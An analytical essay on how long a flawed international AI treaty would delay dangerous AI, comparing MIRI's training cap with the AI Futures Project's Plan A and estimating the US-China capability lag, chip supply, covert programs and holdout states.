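# How much time a flawed AI treaty would buy

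## The dispute: two years or a decade

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international treaty under which states would stop, or tightly limit, the training of more capable artificial intelligence. They worry that companies will otherwise build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. The treaty is meant to give researchers more years to work on that problem. But some states might not join, others might sign and cheat, and the treaty might collapse after a few years. Estimates of how long such a flawed treaty would still delay dangerous AI range from about two years to more than a decade.

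The disagreement became public in spring 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published an essay called "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". He condemned violence against AI researchers and called instead for a treaty on AI hardware. A critic on the forum replied that international law could not prevent extinction either, since powerful states ignore their commitments whenever they like. The critic also rejected the fallback argument that even an imperfect treaty which buys two years is better than none, arguing that cautious developers would stop while authoritarian governments carried on.

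One commenter thought the two-year estimate was far too low, arguing that if the United States stopped, China would need so long to catch up that the treaty would buy "at least a decade". The commenter said another state, such as Russia, India or the United Arab Emirates, could shorten that time only by hiring away the scientists, buying a huge stock of chips and running its own program for ten years without intervention. The commenter also doubted that such a program could stay secret, because the treaty would make large quantities of chips traceable, but conceded that a state searching for methods that need far fewer chips would be frightening.

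The critic took the two-year figure from the argument under attack, and the commenter offered the decade without a calculation. More careful work has produced similar figures. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months, and that a US-China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would be undone by the next closest developer, "likely in a couple of years". They work at MIRI and want a treaty, and they use the low figure to argue for worldwide enforcement. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, calculates that a secret program inside a well-monitored treaty would need more than ten years, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander,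 who contributed some of the plan's text.

### Why the proposals act on chips

Frontier training means training an AI model to be at least as capable as the best existing models. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers that determine how it responds) until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

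An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips that computes as fast as one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. MIRI's treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets that speed at 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. Training compute is hardware speed multiplied by training time. At half their rated speed, a thousand H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks, and sixteen H100s take four years.

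Frontier training also takes data, skilled people and good algorithms, but these are hard to count and easy to copy or move. Chips are easier to control. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Alexander points out that only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China. If two governments agreed to do so, they could monitor most of the world's new AI chips where they are made.

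The LessWrong critic answered that these chips are the bottleneck only at present, and that a country such as Russia could spread training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers that no satellite would notice. The commenter replied that training needs fast connections between machines, which favors putting them in one place, and that a program using even one percent of the world's ordinary processors would be conspicuous. That seems a fair reply about servers, but it is a weaker answer to the critic's other point, that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues accept that the capability of models trained with a fixed amount of compute rises quickly over time, and that new development methods could weaken their agreement.

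### Two designs

MIRI proposes capping training outright. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The coalition also locates existing chips, tracks new ones from the factory, and allows no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) outside monitored facilities. MIRI's draft treaty gives states 120 days to gather their larger clusters at declared sites, and it sets a tighter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. Because better algorithms could eventually make even small runs dangerous, the agreement prohibits research that advances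 toward superintelligence and uses interviews and whistleblowers to help catch violations. States that stay out face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until someone could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China keep training larger models, but only in data centers that each side can inspect. They send all new chips to licensed sites and trace the old ones through sales records and other evidence; the team expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. A shared ceiling on capability rises until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause at AI on the level of the most gifted humans and use it, inside guarded facilities, to work on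 making more powerful AI safe. Progress comes mostly from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The governments try to hold back algorithms, since a better algorithm would also help anyone with a few hidden chips, and they make research public so that companies gain less by racing to find new methods. In *AI 2040*, the project's scenario setting out the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team offers this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

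A state that withdrew from MIRI's agreement after eight years would have old models, restricted research and whatever chips it could take back from the monitored sites. A state that withdrew from Plan A at the same point would have far more computing power and AI systems close to the best human experts. But Plan A offers members something in return for staying, and Alexander thinks a treaty under which nothing happens for fifty years would probably collapse. He prefers a plan that gets what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

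Both designs begin with a deal that Washington and Beijing have not made. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". As of December 2026, none of these understandings limits training. Washington also tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the two presidents met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve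 humans, Bessent says*.

### What it means to buy time

The time a treaty buys is how much later dangerous AI arrives with the treaty than it would have without it. In this debate, dangerous AI usually means superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want to stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because systems that can do so might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Nobody knows how much training compute either kind of AI would take, so the arrival dates with and without the treaty are both uncertain.

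It is easy to confuse time bought with the time that a follower needs to draw level. Suppose the leader halts with *r* years of work left before dangerous AI. A follower takes *c* years to reach the point where the leader halted (its catch-up time), and then covers the rest of the road *s* times more slowly than the leader would have done. The follower arrives after *c* + *s* × *r* years. The leader would have arrived after *r* years, so:

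time bought = *c* + (*s* − 1) × *r*

With a catch-up time of two years, the treaty buys about two years if the leader halted just before reaching dangerous AI, because *r* is then close to zero. With the same catch-up time, it buys 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 years if the leader still had four years to go and the follower moves at a third of the leader's pace. These inputs are invented, but two people who agree on the catch-up time could still take opposite sides in the LessWrong exchange. Scher and colleagues add a similar caveat to their estimate of a "couple of years", noting that the distance from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear.

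AI development can continue despite a treaty through a holdout state, a covert program or the treaty's collapse. A holdout state has not joined and develops AI openly, but it may struggle to buy chips if the members control the supply. A covert program is forbidden AI development that a treaty member hides from the others. It can draw on the country's existing experts and hardware, but it can use only the chips it can conceal, and discovery may end it. In Plan A, these are the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find. The same formula covers both holdout states and covert programs, with a large *s* for a covert program because it has so few chips.

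If a treaty collapses after eight years and its former members pick up exactly where they left off, it has bought eight years. But they may be able to progress faster than they would have without the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that computing power accumulated under Plan A could allow a sudden burst of AI progress that limited hardware would otherwise have prevented. The AI Futures Project knows of the problem and proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. It is unclear whether two rivals would accept such an arrangement.

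Dangerous AI arrives by whichever route is fastest, so that route sets the delay. Suppose that, compared with when the leader would have built it without a treaty, a holdout state would build it three years later, a covert program twelve years later, and the former members eight years later after a collapse. The treaty buys three years, and better inspections that delay the covert program to twenty years add nothing. Uncertainty shortens the expected delay further, because any one route is enough. If each of the three routes had an independent one-in-five chance of producing dangerous AI within five years, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In practice the routes are connected, since a holdout that gets close, or a covert program that is discovered, could cause the treaty to collapse.

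The estimates that opened the dispute concern different leaks. The "couple of years" from Scher and colleagues applies to a holdout state after both the United States and China have stopped. Plan A's decade applies to a covert program with a small share of one country's chips. The LessWrong commenter was thinking of China continuing its work after an American halt, or a newcomer building a program almost from nothing. A treaty could therefore hold back a covert program for more than ten years and still fail after two because of a state that never signed.

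There is also a real disagreement about how much other countries could do with AI. Astral Codex Ten treats their participation in Plan A as a courtesy because it thinks none of them could do much anyway. Scher and colleagues expect one of them to reach today's frontier in about two years if nobody stops it. If they are right, Plan A's decade depends on bringing those countries in, and the delay from a treaty between only the two leading countries depends first on how far behind the next developer is.

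## How far behind the followers are

China is the closest follower. Researchers measure its lag by finding the older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. In 2026 most such comparisons gave a lag of four to eight months. But that lag was measured while American developers kept advancing. Under a treaty they would stop, so the short lag doesn't by itself rule out the claim that a treaty would buy a decade.

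### What the tests found

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many standard tests of AI (benchmarks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its researchers took the best Chinese model and worked out how long ago the best American model had scored about the same. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

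Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed, so this roughly compares the two countries. From January to late May 2026, the open models trailed by four months on average. That figure treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for error in the scores. Under a stricter rule requiring the open model to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

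The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. On published competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

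Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a leading American model released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a seven-month-old American model that had not been at the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers GLM-5.2, a stronger model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the network attack, where AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with an American model from February on cyber skills and with one from December on overall capability, which puts it four and six months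 behind.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, briefly seemed to close the gap with American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), notes that on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat the American developer Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and its stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can also do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

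A week after K3's release, joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave less favorable results. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The joint results give no figure in months, but they fit his estimate better than they fit a vanished lead. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) nevertheless treats K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In October, GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's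 *Open-weight models*.

Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some testers may run the open models through outside hosts that degrade them. American companies also hold back some of their best models. In an online exchange titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant argued that a Chinese model from April 2026 slightly outscored an American one from February. Another replied that Anthropic was already running a newer model, Mythos, internally in February, which put the true gap at about six months. AISI may have slightly overstated the lag, since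 its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, the smallest gap on record, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best Chinese model 47 points and the best American one 65 on a different index, whose method had recently changed. Converting either gap into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

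If the United States and China both stopped, the follower would be some other country, and there is little evidence about how far behind it would be. In Epoch AI's data, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scores 135, about the same as some leading American models from the previous autumn, though the margin of error extends ten points lower. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-40B scores 104 in Epoch AI's newer table, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which also came out in spring 2023. The French result suggests that Scher and colleagues' estimate of about two years for the next developer is plausible, and perhaps too long. But there was no treaty at the time, and Mistral could study the leaders' models and buy foreign chips.

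### Chasing, catching up and going beyond

The lag depends on how fast the leader has been moving, and the catch-up time on how fast the follower would move after a halt. Both follow from the gap in capability:

lag = gap ÷ leader's past pace

catch-up time = gap ÷ follower's future pace

The follower is 8 points behind a leader that gained 14 points a year, so it trails by about seven months. It would need the same time to reach the leader's current level at the leader's old pace, 14 months at half that pace, and a little over two years at a quarter of it. Catching up would take ten years only if the follower slowed to 0.8 points a year, less than 6% of the leader's old pace, or 11% if the true gap is twice as large, as the private benchmarks suggest. This calculation is rough, because a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down. Even so, catching up is unlikely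 to take a decade unless something almost stops the follower.

Chinese developers have so far kept close to the American pace. A follower moving at three quarters of the leader's speed would fall three months further behind every year, but the measurements since 2023 don't show the gap widening steadily like that. Chinese developers have kept up with much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

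However, they did it behind a leader who kept showing them what worked. Some of that help would outlast a halt, because followers could still study the frozen models, and the leader would no longer be advancing. Matching an old model can also take less hardware than building it did, partly because methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about an eleventh of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

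Followers could still take longer to catch up than the lag suggests if the leader stopped just after a large jump in ability. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. But after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, DeepSeek had a capable open version within four months.

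Once the follower catches up, it has to find the next improvements itself, and nobody has seen a Chinese developer do this at the frontier. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese laboratories have stayed a few months behind for three years, which shows that they can follow quickly but tells us almost nothing about how fast they would move with nobody ahead of them.

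### What followers take from leaders

Followers read the leaders' published research, hire people who know how the work is done, and buy or rent the same chips. They can also use distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and any visible reasoning. Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, argues that distillation replaces part of an expensive process of discovery with cheaper learning from a stronger model, and that it shortens the costly last stretch between a strong model and the frontier. The firm credits China's success to world-class researchers, substantial compute and good engineering as well as distillation.

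American laboratories regard distillation as an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described in October 2026 how it had strengthened its defenses. Developers also hide their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with the tighter defenses. Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the common belief that distillation produced their major advances of recent years.

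The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer copying them would find fewer good answers to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills.

A halt in training would not immediately end distillation. MIRI's agreement lets people keep using today's AI, and a holdout with weaker models could keep learning from it unless the companies managed to block its access. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale copying slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to stop state-backed copying. But the leaders would train no better models during the halt, so a follower that had caught up with the public models would have nothing left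 to distill unless it stole a model the leaders had never released.

Published methods would remain available too. MIRI's ban on research would stop new ones from appearing in member states, whereas a holdout might keep getting ideas from the research made public under Plan A. Know-how could spread faster after a halt, because many frontier researchers would lose their usual work and a holdout could try to hire them, as the LessWrong commenter foresaw. Chips are the easiest thing to withhold, since members could refuse to sell or rent them, but a holdout would keep the chips it already had and any it could make.

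### Where a decade could come from

If the United States stopped and China carried on, as the LessWrong commenter imagined, China would take about seven months at its recent pace to reach the point where the United States stopped. The formula from the previous section, time bought = *c* + (*s* − 1) × *r*, then gives the slowdown *s* in China's progress beyond that point that the treaty would need to produce a given delay.

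| Years of work the leader had left (*r*) | Slowdown needed to buy 2 years | Slowdown needed to buy 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 10.4 times |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 8 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

With no slowdown, the treaty buys only the seven months. Scher and colleagues' figure of about six months for an American pause fits that assumption. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Amodei makes a similar argument, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

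A decade's delay is possible on these numbers, but it depends heavily on when the halt comes. China would have to work at about 30% of the American pace if dangerous AI was four years away at the time of the halt, and at less than 10% if it was one year away. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have reason to doubt the commenter's decade, even if they agree that China would struggle alone.

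A halt could slow the followers sharply. Chinese developers have made up for a large shortage of computing power partly by learning from others, and a halt would take away the new models they learn from. If the treaty's members also cut off chips, the follower would have to do its own exploratory research with even less hardware. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the US government recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases as a result. It estimates that the loss of chips and the barriers to distillation could together lengthen the Chinese lag, now three to six months, to as much as nine months.

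That is a forecast, and it rests partly on secondhand reports. Even if it proves right, a few extra months would be weak evidence that a follower would work at a third of the leader's speed, since a burst of progress by American laboratories would also widen the lag. But these restrictions are much milder than what a determined coalition could impose, and China still has American models to learn from. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, however, thinks the narrowing gap in LiveBench scores calls the usefulness of export controls into question, the Business Times reports. He attributes China's gains to its researchers' growing expertise and their skill in adapting models to domestic hardware. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its work to Huawei's chips.

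A long delay is more plausible if China has joined the treaty and the holdout is a smaller country. That country could no longer learn from new American or Chinese advances, and it would probably lose both countries as sources of new chips. It might still catch up in a couple of years if it had bought enough hardware before the halt, because it could still copy the frozen models and published methods. To go further, it would have to make discoveries of a kind that had so far required the world's largest laboratories, using chips it could not easily replace.

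## What a state needs to run a frontier program

A frontier program needs AI chips, electricity, researchers and money. A state that has lost its foreign suppliers also needs factories that can make more chips. A large or rich country could gather most of this within a year or two, but building the factories takes far longer. Huawei leads China's effort to make its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

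### From operations to chips

The number of chips in a training run follows from its training compute:

chips = training compute ÷ (useful speed per chip × seconds of training)

Chips never reach their rated speed in a large training run, partly because they wait for data from one another. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that developers get 40% of that speed, which for an H100 is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over a 100-day run, each H100 therefore performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations (FLOP). Berg and Ho put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 6,000 H100s running for 100 days. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 145,000 H100s over the same period.

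The table also shows power and cost, based on figures from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to an earlier AI Futures Project scenario. Dean estimates that chips from 2023 use 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including power for the rest of the data center, and that the total cost per H100-equivalent is $20,000 in 2026.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s, 100 days | H100s, one year | Power, 100-day run | Cost, 100-day run |
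|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed limit | 10²⁴ | 290 | 80 | 0.4 MW | $6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 1,700 | 8 MW | $120 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 40,000 | 190 MW | $2.9 billion |
| Hypothetical future model | 10²⁹ | 29 million | 8 million | 38 GW | $580 billion |

The training run in the last row uses 200 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Nobody knows whether dangerous AI would take that much, more, or much less. A state with no competitors close behind could also train more slowly on fewer chips, but only up to a point. Grok 4's training would take about 2,500 years on the 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

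These figures cover only a single training run, which is one part of a frontier program. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out what works, and they use existing models to generate training data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Where an estimate in the table counts only the earlier training, the compute for reinforcement learning is extra. Dean expected a leading company in 2027 to use about 20% of its chips for training runs, 20% for generating data and 35% for experiments. On that split, a company with 145,000 chips in training would have about 725,000 in total, or 580,000 if it had no customers to serve.

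A state trying to get past the point where the leaders stopped would have to run many experiments that a state copying an existing model could skip, so it would probably need several hundred thousand chips even if its training runs were only the size of Grok 4's.

The leading companies already have more. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Anthropic had over a million, up from about 209,000 a year earlier. Many of those chips are used to serve customers, although Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. A 100-day run on a fifth of OpenAI's chips could have reached 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's total. The frontier in late 2026 is therefore probably well above the third row of the table.

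### Who has the chips

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million.

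Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* reports that the top laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so a government that took over its country's data centers could run a much larger program than any company does today. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling American chips this way would have multiplied the compute of the largest project in 2025 by four or five.

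China could do the same on a smaller scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about a million of these in other countries. Of the rest, Chinese firms made about 900,000, about 460,000 were imported legally, and about 450,000 were smuggled in. The rented and smuggled amounts are the least certain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 for the smuggled chips.

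A treaty coalition could end the rentals, which would leave about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. That number has some independent support. In a reply to ChinaTalk, a reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents could in theory train twelve models of Grok 4's size at once, but they belong to competing companies, come from a dozen manufacturers and include many H20s, which Nvidia designed to be slow enough at arithmetic to satisfy American export rules. Nvidia also won't repair smuggled clusters. Even so, a third of the total would be enough for a serious program. If only the United States halted, China would have enough chips to reach the point where the Americans stopped. A shortage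 would matter afterwards, when China needed more chips for larger runs and its own experiments.

### Why factories are the hardest part to replace

Chips fail and lose value as they age, so a state outside the treaty would eventually have to make new ones to replace its stock. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all AI processors in a couple of plants. Their circuits are so fine that printing them takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes.

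The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that they can supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. Joining the processor and memory in a single package is difficult enough that Dean expected packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, to limit world production through 2027.

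MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. MIRI is defending its own proposal, but China's experience supports the claim. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, prints fine circuits with older machines in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made EUV machines only after 2030. Until then, SMIC can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei's best chip in 2026 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

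Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that Nvidia's later B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The gap has since widened to nearly seven times, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 17 times in 2027, though these later comparisons use a 4-bit number format that favors Nvidia. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei's networking will soon connect as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster.

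Memory is an even tighter limit than the processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. But China makes very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and only about 240,000 of those chips will contain Chinese HBM. Half of Huawei's chips will use slower memory, which suits some of the work of running a model but is a handicap for other tasks. Most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls tightened or have smuggled in since, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

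Forecasts for the rest of the decade vary widely. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, around 1% of Nvidia's output. By 2030 the figure could be 12 to 18 million a year if, optimistically, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports an SMIC target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and half a million by 2030, but SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

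Which of these forecasts is right could determine whether an American halt gains a decade. A year-long run of 10²⁹ FLOP takes about 8 million H100s. Huawei would need eight years to make the equivalent at the 2028 rate, but five to eight months at the optimistic 2030 rate. People who think China would be stuck for ten years without American chips are in effect assuming that its memory industry will fall well short of its plans. A coalition could make that shortfall more likely by refusing to sell China manufacturing equipment, as MIRI's agreement would do to any holdout.

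Chinese chips are also harder to use for training than their rated speed suggests. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei hardware, and it plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. At their rated speed, these equal about 80,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in six months. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models, and that leading Chinese laboratories still depend largely on Nvidia for training.

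If China joined the treaty, holdouts would lose the one country close to building a second supply chain. A newcomer would start with no experienced chipmaker like SMIC, no memory industry and no access to chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, despite China's existing chip industry. A country without such an industry seems likely to need more than a decade to build one, although no one has tried under these conditions.

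### Power, researchers and money

Electricity is easier to find. Grok 4's training run would take about 190 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. OpenAI's whole fleet used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a third of New York City's average consumption. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, but a government doesn't have to wait for a new one if it can divert electricity from existing customers. Data centers can go up quickly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, and that the industry would normally consider 16 months very impressive.

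Power becomes a serious problem only for much larger programs. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming newer chips that do more computation per watt. Dean's figures for 2027 imply about twice that. A holdout that could get only old H100s would need some 35 gigawatts to run the same number, so its power problem would result from its lack of newer chips.

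Researchers are the hardest input to count, and also the easiest to move, since a team can relocate in months. MIRI thinks so few people can advance frontier AI that a few departures could make a disproportionate difference. Their knowledge would stay useful for longer than it does today, because the treaty would hold back the methods that would otherwise replace it. A determined government could afford the salaries. Paying 200 researchers $10 million a year each, an invented but generous figure, would cost $2 billion a year, about an eighth of what OpenAI spent renting computing power in 2025.

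To try to stop this, MIRI's agreement would have members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, supervise or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a holdout to do such work would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from traveling there. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects, so a holdout would have to offer them more. These measures would probably deter most people with families and careers in member states. They would be much less effective against researchers who left before the treaty took effect, or a holdout's own citizens who had learned the work abroad and gone home.

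Hiring experienced people would help a holdout most in catching up, because they would already know which methods worked and which expensive mistakes to avoid. But researchers can test very few ideas without chips.

Europe gives some idea of what a rich region can do with little computing power or top AI talent. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that little of the top AI talent works there, yet it estimates that European companies are just 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Five percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 750,000, five times what Grok 4's training run required. This makes it more plausible that a wealthy outsider could catch up in a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues expect, although Mistral and other European companies didn't have to work under a treaty.

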